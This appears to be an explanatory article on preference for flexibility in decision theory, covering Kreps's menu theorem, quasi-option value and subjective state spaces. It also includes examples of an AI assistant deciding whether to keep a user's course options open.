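# Preference for flexibility: formal models of keeping options open for wants not yet known, and their use in AI assistants

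## Choosing now what can be chosen later

In decision theory, a preference for flexibility is a desire to keep options open. A person who has it ranks every set of options at least as high as any smaller set drawn from it, and sometimes strictly higher. The idea applies to two-stage choices, where a decision today determines what the person can choose from tomorrow. Economists have applied it to investment, the environment and the value of freedom. It is also relevant to AI systems that act for people, because such a system often has to act before the person knows what they want.

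In the standard example, from the economist David Kreps, a diner books a restaurant today and orders a meal on arriving. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out what the choice of restaurant can show about how the diner views the later choice of meal. An *option* is one thing the person could end up choosing, here a meal. A *menu* is a set of options from which the person will choose one later. Curly brackets mark a menu, so {steak, fish} is a restaurant that serves both dishes and {steak} is one that serves only steak.

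A *preference* is a ranking of the options a person might choose between. Economists usually require it to be consistent, so someone who ranks steak above fish and fish above soup must also rank steak above soup. *Utility* is a number assigned to each option, with higher numbers for options ranked higher. When outcomes are uncertain, *expected utility* is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

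Decision theorists can't observe a diner's utilities directly, so they infer them from choices. Their main tool is the *representation theorem*, a proof that a ranking satisfies certain conditions, called *axioms*, exactly when a certain formula describes it. A famous example is Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) summarizes. If a person's ranking of uncertain actions satisfies Savage's axioms, there is a utility for each consequence and a probability for each state of the world such that the person always prefers the action with the higher expected utility.

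Their umbrella example can illustrate such an inference. Buying an umbrella has a payoff of 5 if it rains and 6 if it does not; saving the money has a payoff of 0 if it rains and 8 if it does not. If the probability of rain is p, the average payoff is 6 − p for buying and 8 − 8p for saving, so buying is better when p exceeds 2/7. Someone who buys the umbrella behaves *as if* they thought the probability of rain was at least 2/7, whether or not they had a number in mind.

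### A diner who knows what they will want

Suppose the diner knows today exactly what they will want tomorrow, will do the choosing themselves, and cares only about the meal. Then a menu is worth as much as its best item. Write u for the utility of a meal and V for the value of a menu:

V(A) = the largest u(x) among the options x in A

Under what economists call the indirect-utility criterion, a menu is worth as much as its best item. If steak is worth 10 and fish 6, a restaurant that serves both is worth 10, the same as one that serves only steak, so the diner would pay nothing extra for the option of fish. For any two menus A and B, the best item in the combined menu must come from A or from B, so V(A ∪ B) is the larger of V(A) and V(B), and the combined menu is never strictly better than both.

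The converse also holds, which makes the benchmark testable. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) credits the result to Kreps. Suppose a diner ranks menus consistently and, whenever menu A is at least as good as menu B, is indifferent to adding all of B to A. Then there is a ranking of single dishes such that the diner judges every menu by its best dish. For finite menus, the proof ranks dishes by the diner's ranking of one-dish menus. It then starts with only the best dish on a given menu and adds the others one at a time. Each new dish is no better than the menu so far, so adding it leaves the diner indifferent, and the full menu is as good as its best dish alone.

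So if a diner strictly prefers {steak, fish} to {steak}, and also to {fish}, some part of the benchmark fails for them, but we can't tell which part from the ranking alone. The ranking depends partly on who chooses the dish. Barberà and colleagues point out that if chance picked it, a steak lover who maximizes expected utility would rank {steak, fish} between {steak} and {fish}. A diner who does choose may want the longer menu for at least four reasons. They may learn something about the world, such as whether the fish is fresh. Their tastes may change. They may value having a choice for its own sake, or want room for possibilities that have not occurred to them yet.

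### Waiting for news

The clearest case of keeping options open until more information arrives comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, using the choice between preserving and developing a tract of land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point using a planned ring motorway around Paris with public forests in its path. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in a two-period model where development is irreversible, future benefits are uncertain, and the uncertainty is resolved at the start of the second period.

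Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now, or leave it alone for ten years and decide then. Flooding now brings 10 in the first decade and 50 afterwards. Leaving the valley alone brings nothing in the first decade. After that, the untouched valley is worth 100 if its plants prove useful to medicine, which has probability 0.4, and nothing if they do not. The government can still flood it at that point and get the 50.

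In ten years the government will know whether the plants are worth 100 or nothing. It will keep the valley if they are worth 100 and flood it if they are worth nothing, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, which is more than the 60 from flooding now. An analyst who replaces the plants' uncertain value with its average, 40, misses this. Because 40 is less than the reservoir's 50, the analyst assumes the government will flood in ten years anyway, values waiting at 50, and wrongly concludes that it should flood now.

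The gap of 20 between the two estimates of waiting is the *quasi-option value*. With P and D for the second-period values of preserving and developing, and E for the average over what may turn out:

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]) = 70 − 50 = 20

It can never be negative, because choosing the better action in each case does at least as well as always taking the same one. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages. Usage varies, though. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, suggests reserving the term for the gain over the best immediate commitment, which in the valley is 70 − 60 = 10.

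The case for waiting depends on both the learning and the irreversibility. Without the news, waiting is worth 50 again and the government should flood the valley. It should also flood if it could later drain the reservoir at no cost and get the valley back intact, because it would collect the first 10 and still face the same choice in ten years, for a total of 80.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives over time whatever the government does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". If the only way to find out whether a project works is to start building it, the government learns nothing by waiting, and the case for delay can fail. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) adds that some results about this value need modifying when a developer can choose how much to build, rather than only whether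 to build.

The value of keeping a choice open varies widely. The OECD chapter cites Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that quasi-option value justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as estimating what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. It also cites Corrigan and colleagues (2008), who asked 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. The cost of committing now, and so giving up a year in which to learn, was more than 75% of average willingness to pay.

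Standard expected utility theory is enough to handle all of this. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) define the brittleness of an action as its expected shortfall from whatever would have been best with hindsight, and they prove that the least brittle action is always the one with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of choosing with hindsight is the same whichever action is being assessed, so minimizing the shortfall is the same as maximizing expected utility. An expected utility calculation that covers the whole problem, including later choices, therefore already accounts for this sort of flexibility.

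### Not knowing one's own future tastes

Unlike the government in the valley example, which knows what it cares about but lacks a fact, a diner can have every fact about two restaurants and still not know whether they will want steak tomorrow.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans took up this kind of uncertainty in the early 1960s, in an essay that appeared in 1964 as *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. In a discussion published by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described the aim as a ranking that includes "the possibility of its own revision". Someone with such a ranking would give up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". His example was a planner who builds equipment that can make many kinds of goods, although more specialized equipment would be cheaper if the planner already knew what to produce. Koopmans admitted that his speculations "did not carry very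 far" and that the idea was hard to formalize. The example also does not by itself separate changing tastes from new information about the world, because a planner with fixed tastes might buy the same equipment when future costs are uncertain.

The restaurant example separates them better. Suppose the diner is equally likely to want steak or fish tomorrow, and that a meal is worth 10 if it is the one they want and 4 if it is the other. Each one-dish restaurant is worth 7 on average. The restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because the diner will order whichever dish they turn out to want. The combined menu is worth more than either dish alone, which the benchmark rules out. The difference of 3 comes from the same formula as the quasi-option value, with uncertainty about appetite replacing uncertainty about medicinal plants.

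The evidence differs. Botanists can publish what they find in the valley for others to check, but no one can observe a diner's future appetite until the diner orders. A theorist modelling that appetite today has only today's bookings to go on. From choices like these, Kreps proved that, under suitable axioms, a person who likes larger menus chooses as if "uncertain about future tastes".

### Freedom, and possibilities nobody has listed

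By the benchmark, someone who is certain to eat the apple is indifferent to whether the bowl also holds an orange. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair of menus to introduce the idea that freedom of choice may have value in itself. To meet the paper's test, a person must judge that menu A offers more freedom than menu B, that the best item in B is at least as good as the best item in A, and that A is nevertheless better all things considered.

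They gave 4,902 people in ten countries 15 comparisons of menus, set in the context of choosing a hospital. More than 80% of participants showed the pattern at least once, but that is a low bar with 15 comparisons. The pattern appeared in 48% of the cases where a participant's other answers allowed it, which is more informative.

Philosophers have given several reasons for caring about choice in this way. Barberà and colleagues trace one to John Stuart Mill, who held that choosing develops a person's faculties, and another to Robert Nozick, who held that shaping one's own life gives it meaning. Patrick Suppes, in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, argued that in various situations it is natural to care more about future freedom of decision than about current expected utility. Other theorists have ranked menus by freedom alone, some simply by counting the options.

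Someone may prefer {apple, orange} to {apple} because they value freedom of choice or because they are unsure of their own tastes, and it is hard to tell which from the preference alone. Klaus Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* therefore develops a single formal model that can be read either way. Ferreira and colleagues checked whether a preference for flexibility could explain their results and concluded that it does not.

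People may also keep options open to allow for things that have not occurred to them, which is different from thinking those things impossible. Dekel and colleagues suggest a way to tell the difference. The remark "you might or might not want ramen" is true whatever the diner wants, but it can change which restaurant they book if they had never thought of ramen. It should have no effect on a diner who had already considered ramen and given it no chance of appealing to them.

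Chávez and Shachter make the same distinction using two imaginary advisers. A clairvoyant can answer any precise question, such as how the next coin will land. Only a psychic could answer "will anything strange happen?", which is the question a person needs answered when they do not know what to ask. In their example, someone planning a river crossing prepares for a snapped oar and a sudden storm, but then the boat springs a leak. They think no plan can allow for every such surprise. The best an analyst can do is study how well a plan works under the surprises on the list and take that as a clue to how well it will work under others.

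In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his own model as a model of unforeseen contingencies, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini note in *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*. In their 1998 survey, they still thought it was too early to say that anyone had found a convincing model of such contingencies.

### A course or a voucher

An *assistant* here is an AI system that acts for a person and so affects which options that person will have. Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange an evening course for the autumn. The assistant can enrol the user in course A today, or buy a voucher that the user can later exchange for course A or a different one. If asked to choose now, the user leans towards A, but they cannot yet say what they will want in the autumn.

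If the assistant treats this user like the diner who knows their own mind, the voucher is worth only as much as the course the user now likes best, which is A. Any extra charge for the voucher then makes enrolling in A the better choice. Each reason for keeping options open counts against that conclusion, but they call for different behaviour. If the user is missing a timetable that comes out next week, the assistant can wait, read it and then enrol them. It cannot look up the user's future tastes, so it has to estimate them from what the user says and does. A user who likes to choose loses something when the assistant enrols them, even if it picks the right course. And the course that would suit the user best may be one that neither of them has thought of, which makes the range of courses the voucher covers very important.

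It also matters how the user will learn what they want. Some people can tell whether they want to study statistics by thinking it over for a month, while others find out by sitting through two lectures. For the second group, the voucher keeps the choice open but doesn't help them make it. Enrolling in A might serve them better, provided they can drop out. So the assistant has to judge what an open choice is worth to this user and whether keeping it open will help them find out what they want.

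## How Kreps derives hidden future tastes from menu choices

To judge whether the voucher is worth its extra cost, an assistant needs a description of what the user might want in the autumn. Kreps's theorem shows when a ranking of menus is enough to construct that description. Kreps starts with a diner's ranking of restaurants and derives a list of possible future tastes that would explain it.

Suppose the restaurants in a town serve steak, chicken or both, and a diner ranks {steak, chicken} first, {steak} second and {chicken} last. The ranking fits a diner who has a 0.9 chance of wanting steak tomorrow and a 0.1 chance of wanting chicken, if the dish they want is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Then {steak} is worth 0.9, {chicken} is worth 0.1 and {steak, chicken} is worth 1.

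It is easy to guess tastes that explain a ranking of menus when there are only two dishes. Twenty dishes make more than a million possible menus, and it is hard to tell whether any list of tastes could explain a given ranking of them all. Kreps found two axioms that determine whether such a list exists.

### The two axioms

A ≽ B means that the diner finds menu A at least as good as menu B, A ≻ B that they find it strictly better, and A ∼ B that they are indifferent. There are finitely many dishes, and every menu has at least one. The diner can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

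The first axiom is the preference for flexibility itself:

If A contains B, then A ≽ B.

The reasoning is that the diner can always ignore the extra dishes. This fails for people who would rather not see the dessert list, but Kreps's theorem applies only to people for whom it holds.

The second axiom concerns additions that are worth nothing:

If A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

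Suppose a diner is no better off when a steak restaurant adds chicken to its menu, presumably because they would never choose the chicken over the steak. If the restaurant then adds fish, the diner can still order steak, so the chicken should still add nothing for them. The axiom applies only when going from smaller menus to larger ones. The same diner may be glad of chicken at a fish restaurant that doesn't serve steak.

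This axiom is a weak form of diminishing returns. It requires only that an item that adds no value to a menu still add none when the menu grows. It can't require the value of chicken to shrink by some amount as the menu grows, because a ranking records only the order of the menus.

The second axiom suits people who will choose only one option. A shopper who takes home several things can easily violate it. For example, a left glove adds nothing for that shopper if the shop sells only hats, but it adds a lot if the shop sells hats and right gloves. A modeller can fix this by treating the pair of gloves as a single option, though this makes the list of options longer.

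A diner who knows what they will want satisfies both axioms, but Kreps drops the stronger condition that every menu is worth exactly as much as its best dish.

### The formula

Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies the two axioms exactly when there is a finite list of states, and a utility U(x, s) for each dish x in each state s, such that the diner ranks menus by

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the dishes x in A

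A *state* here is one possible future taste. The value of a menu is the sum, over all states, of the utility of the best dish on the menu according to that taste. Probabilities do not appear separately because U already includes them. In the steak and chicken example, steak contributes 0.9 in the first state, which is a probability of 0.9 multiplied by a worth of 1.

Anyone who follows the formula satisfies the axioms. Adding dishes to a menu can't lower the maximum in any state, so it can't lower the sum, which gives the first axiom. For the second, suppose adding B to A leaves the sum unchanged. No maximum can have fallen, so none can have risen either. In every state, then, the best dish in A is at least as good as anything in B. Adding C to A doesn't remove that dish, so adding B to the larger menu still leaves the sum unchanged.

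The other direction is harder, because the proof has to produce tastes from a ranking that doesn't mention any.

### Building the tastes from the ranking

One way to follow the proof is to start with a diner whose tastes are known, keep only their ranking of menus, and see what the proof recovers. There are three dishes. In state 1, which has probability 0.9, steak is worth 1, fish 0.5 and chicken 0. In state 2, with probability 0.1, chicken is worth 1 and the other two nothing. The menu {fish, chicken}, for instance, is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Doing this for all seven menus gives the ranking

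{steak, fish, chicken} ∼ {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak, fish} ∼ {steak} ≻ {fish, chicken} ≻ {fish} ≻ {chicken}

From here on, the proof uses only this line.

Menu A *dominates* menu B if A ∼ A ∪ B, which means that adding B to A doesn't make it any better for the diner. {steak} dominates {fish} because the diner is indifferent between {steak} and {steak, fish}. {steak} doesn't dominate {chicken}, although the diner prefers it to {chicken}, because they like {steak, chicken} even more. A preference for one menu shows only that it is better overall, whereas domination shows that the diner chooses as if the other menu had nothing better to offer under any taste.

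Let f(A) be the set of all dishes that appear on any menu A dominates. For f to be useful, A has to dominate all of f(A) at once, and the second axiom ensures that it does. Suppose A dominates both B and C. Since A ∼ A ∪ B, the axiom gives A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C. Since A ∼ A ∪ C as well, A ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C, so A dominates B and C together. Repeating this step gives A ∼ f(A), so f(A) is the largest set A dominates. The step fails for the glove shopper, because the hats dominate each glove separately but not the pair.

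In the example, f({steak}) is {steak, fish}, and f({steak, chicken}) is {steak, fish, chicken}. The other five menus are {fish}, {chicken}, {steak, fish}, {fish, chicken} and {steak, fish, chicken}, and f(A) = A for each of them. A menu is *full* when f(A) = A, which means that either it already has every dish or any further dish would make it strictly better.

The proof needs two facts about full menus:

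- If one full menu contains another and has more dishes, it is strictly better. By the first axiom it is at least as good. If the diner were indifferent, the smaller menu would dominate the larger one, so f would add dishes to it and it would not be full.
- If A lies inside a full menu S, then so does f(A). Adding f(A) to A is worth nothing, so by the second axiom adding f(A) to S is worth nothing either, and a full menu already contains everything it dominates.

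**One state for each full menu.** In the state for a full menu S, every dish on S is worth 0 and every dish not on S is worth the same positive amount, w(S). These tastes are blunt, since each one only divides the dishes into those that will do and those that won't. In the example they are:

- for {fish, chicken}, a taste that only steak satisfies
- for {steak, fish}, a taste that only chicken satisfies
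- for {chicken}, a taste that steak or fish satisfies
- for {fish}, a taste that steak or chicken satisfies

The menu with everything on it gives a state in which every dish is worth 0, so it adds nothing to any sum.

A menu A has value w(S) in the state for S unless all of A lies inside S. By the second fact above, A lies inside S exactly when f(A) does, so A and f(A) always have the same total. They should, because the diner is indifferent between them. The remaining step is to choose the amounts w(S) so that the totals rank the full menus in the right order.

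The amounts can be chosen one full menu at a time, starting with the best. A full menu's shortfall is its own amount plus the amounts of all the full menus that contain it. Those larger menus are strictly better, so their amounts are already set, and a large enough value for the menu's own amount will put it as far below the better menus as it needs to be. If the diner is indifferent between several full menus, the same method can give them equal shortfalls.

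The menu with all three dishes has a shortfall of 0. The next menu, {steak, fish}, gets an amount of 1, so its shortfall is 1. {fish, chicken} ranks lower and gets an amount of 2, so its shortfall is 2. {fish} is contained in both of those menus, so its shortfall starts at 1 + 2 = 3, and its own amount of 1 raises it to 4. {chicken} is contained in {fish, chicken}, so its shortfall starts at 2. It has to rank below {fish}, so it gets an amount of 3, which raises its shortfall to 5. The four amounts sum to 7, and each menu is worth 7 minus its shortfall.

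| Menu | Value under the original tastes | f(menu) | Value under the constructed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak, fish, chicken | 1 | steak, fish, chicken | 7 |
| steak, chicken | 1 | steak, fish, chicken | 7 |
| steak, fish | 0.9 | steak, fish | 6 |
| steak | 0.9 | steak, fish | 6 |
| fish, chicken | 0.55 | fish, chicken | 5 |
| fish | 0.45 | fish | 3 |
| chicken | 0.1 | chicken | 2 |

The last column puts the menus in the same order as the second, so the construction works, but it doesn't recover the original tastes. The diner started with two tastes, one of which put fish halfway between steak and chicken, and the construction produced four all-or-nothing ones. The theorem guarantees that some list of tastes fits the ranking, and in general many lists do.

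### How few tastes are enough

Mathematicians call a rule like f a *closure operator*. Its result always contains the original set, applying it a second time changes nothing, and a larger set never gives a smaller result. In *Closure and preferences*, Chambers, Miller and Yenmez dropped the requirement that the diner can compare every pair of menus. They proved that a ranking then satisfies one of Kreps's axioms and a few mild conditions if and only if there is a closure operator for which one menu is at least as good as another exactly when the first menu's closure contains the second's.

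A closure operator can leave many pairs of menus unranked. In the three-dish example, the closure of {steak} is {steak, fish} and the closure of {chicken} is {chicken}. Neither closure contains the other, so f does not rank the steak restaurant above the chicken restaurant. That preference is separate information, which enters the proof only through the choice of amounts.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, use f to find the smallest number of tastes that can explain a ranking. In their example, one taste is enough for Alice, who knows how she ranks three items, but Bob, who isn't sure which of two items he will rank first, needs two.

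In general, they discard any full menu that is exactly the overlap of other full menus. They then find the largest group of remaining menus in which no menu contains another. The size of that group is the number of tastes needed. In the three-dish example, {fish} drops out because it is the overlap of {steak, fish} and {fish, chicken}. {chicken} lies inside {fish, chicken}, and everything lies inside the menu of all three dishes, so the largest group has two members, such as {steak, fish} and {chicken}. Two tastes are therefore enough, the same number the diner started with.

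The count assumes that tastes can rank dishes in several grades, which the tastes in the proof do not. It also allows any rule for combining tastes, such as addition, under which a menu improves overall if it does better on one taste and no worse on the others.

### What the theorem claims

The tastes in Kreps's formula are part of an "as if" description, like the umbrella buyer's probability of rain, and the diner may never have thought about them.

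Someone who counts dishes and always prefers the longer menu satisfies both axioms. They satisfy the second because, for them, an addition is worth nothing only if everything in it is already on the menu. The formula must therefore fit their preferences, and it does if there is one state for each dish, in which that dish is worth 1 and all the others 0. A menu's total is then the number of dishes on it. This represents the person as thinking any dish might turn out to be the only one they want, even though they may know exactly what they will order.

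The theorem still rules some behaviour out, because every taste in the formula has to count in a menu's favour. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxed both of Kreps's axioms and still obtained an additive formula. In a formula of this more general kind, some tastes can count against a menu:

V(A) = Σ max U(x, s) over the positive states − Σ max U(x, s) over the negative states

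Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show that every ranking of menus fits such a formula, with at most 2(2ⁿ − 1) states for n dishes, or 14 for three dishes. We therefore learn nothing about a particular diner from the fit unless we know something about the signs. If a diner's ranking fits with positive states alone, it satisfies both of Kreps's axioms.

The theorem is also of little use for making decisions. Applying it requires the diner's full ranking of menus, and a diner who has that ranking already knows which menu to choose. A real person choosing a restaurant would do better to consider what they might want tomorrow and how likely each possibility is, then compare menus on that basis.

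The same advice makes sense for an assistant deciding whether to buy the voucher. It could offer the user a series of imaginary vouchers and infer possible tastes from the answers, but it is simpler to ask what might put them off course A by the autumn. Inferring tastes from menu choices is more useful when the user can't answer that question, a situation closer to the one that concerned Kreps when he returned to the model in 1992. Even then, the user couldn't realistically rank every menu unless the catalogue were very small, because ten courses already give 1,023 menus.

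### Without the second axiom

Kreps's second axiom is less obvious than the first, so it matters what happens when a diner violates it. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, proved that any ranking that satisfies the first axiom still fits a story about uncertain future tastes. The difference is that the diner is now an extreme pessimist, who values a menu by the taste under which it does worst:

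V(A) = minₛ max U(x, s), again with the maximum taken over the dishes x in A

Suppose a diner of this kind has two possible tastes. Under the first, fish is worth 10, steak 2 and chicken 0. Under the second, chicken is worth 10, steak 4 and fish 0. The menu {steak} is worth 2, because the diner counts only the lower value, which comes from the first taste. Adding chicken helps only under the second taste, so {steak, chicken} is also worth 2. The menu {steak, fish} is worth 4, the value of steak under the second taste, and adding chicken raises it to 10. Chicken therefore adds nothing to {steak} but adds 6 to {steak, fish}, which violates the second axiom.

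The failure depends on an exact tie between {steak} and {steak, chicken}. If the diner also got even a tiny amount of pleasure from every extra dish, every addition would be a strict improvement. The second axiom restricts only additions that are worth nothing, so it would hold automatically, and Kreps's formula would fit this diner too. The axiom is therefore a weaker restriction on behaviour than it first appears. It is also hard to test, because a violation can depend on whether someone is indifferent to an addition or very slightly in favour of it.

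For a finite list of dishes, a short argument shows why the pessimistic formula always works. Each menu B gets a number W(B), higher for better menus, and M is the number for the menu with every dish. Each menu B also defines a taste under which the dishes on B are worth W(B) and all other dishes are worth M. Under that taste, a menu A is worth W(B) if all its dishes are on B, and M otherwise. Its worst result across these tastes is therefore the lowest W(B) among the menus B that contain A. By the first axiom, none of those menus is worse than A, and A is one of them, so the worst result is W(A).

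Richter and Rubinstein (2019), in *Convex preferences*, reach the same formula by a different argument, for rankings in which every addition to a menu is a strict improvement. They study people who judge things by several criteria, such as members of a hiring committee who score candidates on research, teaching and charm. Under a condition that generalizes the textbook notion of convexity, such a person ranks things by their lowest score, provided each criterion has a suitable scale. When the things are menus and the criteria are possible tastes, a menu's lowest score is its value under the taste that values it least.

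The pessimistic formula fits any ranking that satisfies the first of Kreps's axioms, including those that satisfy both. The diner from the start values {steak} at 0.9, {chicken} at 0.1 and both together at 1. The construction above gives them one taste under which steak is worth 0.9 and chicken 1, and another under which steak is worth 1 and chicken 0.1. (The taste for the full menu makes both dishes worth 1, so it does not affect the worst case.) The worst case is 0.9 for {steak}, 0.1 for {chicken} and 1 for both together. These match the diner's original values, although the formula uses no probabilities.

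In the first account, the diner orders steak nine times out of ten. In the second, they order chicken under one taste and steak under the other, and the model doesn't determine how often each taste occurs. An assistant that knew only how the diner ranks the three restaurants would have no grounds for predicting steak nine times out of ten.

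## What menu choices can and cannot reveal about future tastes

Many lists of tastes can fit the same ranking of menus, so an assistant that finds one list still doesn't know what its user might want. In *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, published in 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that two lists can fit the same ranking without having a single taste in common. Their example is the diner who always prefers the longer menu. If the dishes are steak, fish and chicken, this diner fits both of these sets of tastes:

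| | Steak | Fish | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tastes with ties** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Tastes without ties** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Kreps's formula adds up the best result under each taste. With the tied tastes, a menu is worth 4 if it has one dish, 5 if it has two and 6 if it has all three. With the untied tastes, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank menus by length, as the diner does. All six tastes together also rank them by length, so we can't tell from the diner's ranking whether there are three possible tastes or six. We therefore can't measure how uncertain someone is about their future wants by counting the tastes.

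Menu choices leave the rule for combining tastes just as uncertain. Suppose a diner has the three tied tastes and values a menu by multiplying its best results under the first two and adding its best result under the third. Rescaling cannot turn this rule into a sum over the same tastes. But Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini found three other tastes for which adding each menu's best results ranks all seven menus in the same order.

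### Menus of lotteries

One solution is to put lotteries on the menus. A *lottery* is an option that gives the diner each dish with a stated probability, such as a coin toss between steak and fish. The diner learns what they want and picks a lottery from the menu before the dish is drawn. Under each possible future taste, a lottery is worth its expected utility. If steak has utility 1 and fish has utility 2 under one taste, the coin toss is worth 1.5.

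Suppose a menu offers steak or a coin toss between fish and chicken. The best option is worth 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to the three tied tastes, for a total of 5, and 1, 2 and 1.5 to the three untied tastes, for a total of 4.5. Now the restaurant adds a coin toss between steak and fish. The total for the tied tastes stays at 5, because none of them values the new lottery above its best existing option. But the untied taste that ranks fish first, steak second and chicken last gets 1.5 from the new lottery instead of 1, which raises that total from 4.5 to 5. Only a diner with the untied tastes would therefore pay something for the extra lottery.

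Lotteries over dinner are artificial, as the paper acknowledges, although anyone who orders an unfamiliar dish is gambling on how it will taste. Lotteries are more ordinary for an assistant that books places on courses, since being on a waiting list is a lottery between getting a place and not getting one.

The paper proves that lotteries can separate any two lists of this kind. Suppose two finite lists fit the same ranking, but only one includes a taste for spicy food. Each taste on either list is given a ceiling, and menu A contains all the lotteries that no taste values above its ceiling. The ceilings can be chosen so that each excludes some lotteries that the others allow. Menu B drops only the ceiling for the spicy taste, so it has some extra lotteries. Under every other taste, the best lottery on B is worth the same as the best on A, so the list without the spicy taste implies that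 the diner is indifferent between the two menus. If the diner is indifferent between all such pairs of menus, the spicy taste never affects their choices and doesn't belong on either list.

This argument needs the ranking to come from tastes that use expected utility. Besides comparing menus consistently and not being indifferent between all of them, the diner must satisfy two conditions for such tastes to exist:

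- **Continuity.** If the diner strictly prefers one menu to another, they still do after a small enough change to the lotteries on either.
- **Indifference to randomization.** The diner neither gains nor loses if the restaurant adds every possible mixture of the lotteries it already offers. Under expected utility, a mixture is never better than the best lottery in it.

A third condition, *independence*, gives an additive formula. It requires that if menu A is better than menu B, then A mixed with a third menu C is better than B mixed with C in the same proportions. The formula is

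V(A) = Σₛ p(s) max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the lotteries x in A

If a person never finds a larger menu worse, the weights p(s) are positive and can be scaled to add up to 1, like probabilities. If the person sometimes wants a smaller menu, some weights are negative.

Someone might accept independence after comparing two gambles, a coin flip between menus A and C and a coin flip between menus B and C. The gambles differ only when the diner doesn't get C, so a diner who prefers A to B should prefer the first gamble. In a mixed menu, however, the diner picks something from each menu before the coin lands, so independence also assumes that they don't care whether it lands before or after they choose.

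A 2007 correction to *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* showed that these conditions are not quite enough for the additive formula. In general, the ranking must also satisfy a stronger form of continuity, which prevents a tiny change to a menu from having a disproportionate effect on its value. The stronger condition isn't needed for people who never mind extra options.

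Lotteries can also separate the additive formula from the pessimistic one. Both formulas fit the diner who values steak at 0.9, chicken at 0.1 and a menu of both at 1, but they give different values for a single lottery with a 0.9 chance of steak and a 0.1 chance of chicken. Under the additive formula, the lottery is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is less than steak for certain. Under both of the pessimist's tastes (steak 0.9 and chicken 1, or steak 1 and chicken 0.1), it is worth 0.91, so the pessimist prefers it to steak, which is worth only 0.9 in the worst case. We could find out which formula fits by asking the diner to choose between steak and the lottery.

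Real tastes may not follow expected utility, but assuming that they do also keeps the list of tastes short. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini show that if a better result under any taste always makes a menu better, the expected-utility list is at least as short as any other list that fits the person's ranking of menus. Fixing that list also lets us compare people. If Ben likes an addition to a menu whenever Ana does, his list includes all of her tastes.

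### Likely wants and strong wants

Even with lotteries, menu choices can't separate how likely a want is from how strong it would be, because the formula multiplies the two and only the product affects the ranking.

Suppose a user with a course voucher has a 0.1 chance of wanting to study Portuguese, which would then be worth 9, and a 0.9 chance of wanting to take pottery, which would then be worth 1. A course they don't want is worth nothing, so each course adds 0.9 to the voucher's expected value. Another user is equally likely to want either course and values the one they want at 1.8, so each course also adds 0.9 for them. The two users would rank every possible voucher the same way, including vouchers that offer lotteries over the courses.

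This matters when the assistant has to interpret what the user does next, but not when it only has to buy the voucher with the highest expected utility, because the products are enough for that. Suppose the user's wants each month are independent of earlier months, and the user goes five months without choosing Portuguese. The probability of this is 0.59 for the user who rarely wants it and 0.03 for the one who wants it half the time. An assistant that mistook the first user for the second would probably decide that the user had lost interest, and might drop Portuguese from the voucher to save money. The user would then lose something worth 9 to them in the month they needed it.

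The distinction also matters if the assistant is supposed to protect its user from serious losses. A rare loss of 9 and a frequent loss of 1 can have the same product of probability and size, so an assistant that has only the products cannot identify the larger loss and give it priority.

Savage could infer probabilities from bets because he assumed that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. If someone would rather win €10 when it rains than when it stays dry, they must think rain is more likely. But the value of a Portuguese course depends on whether the user turns out to want it. We can't assume that its value is fixed, because the user wants a flexible voucher precisely because it isn't.

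Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini sketch a way around this, using something whose value doesn't depend on the taste, such as money. A discount on Portuguese helps the user only if they take Portuguese, so its value today depends on how likely that is. The user with a 10% chance of wanting Portuguese should be indifferent between €1 off pottery and €9 off Portuguese, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The user who is equally likely to want either course should be indifferent between equal discounts. This assumes that the discounts don't change which course the user takes and that each euro is worth the same under either taste. The second assumption may fail if the user would want Portuguese because of a new job in Lisbon that also changes their income.

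### Circumstances that change the odds

Public events can also help if they make some tastes more likely. In the main example of *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013), a retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and orders stock tomorrow. Only the retailer will know whether demand is high or low. Both sides will see whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can offer the retailer a different range of quantities in each case.

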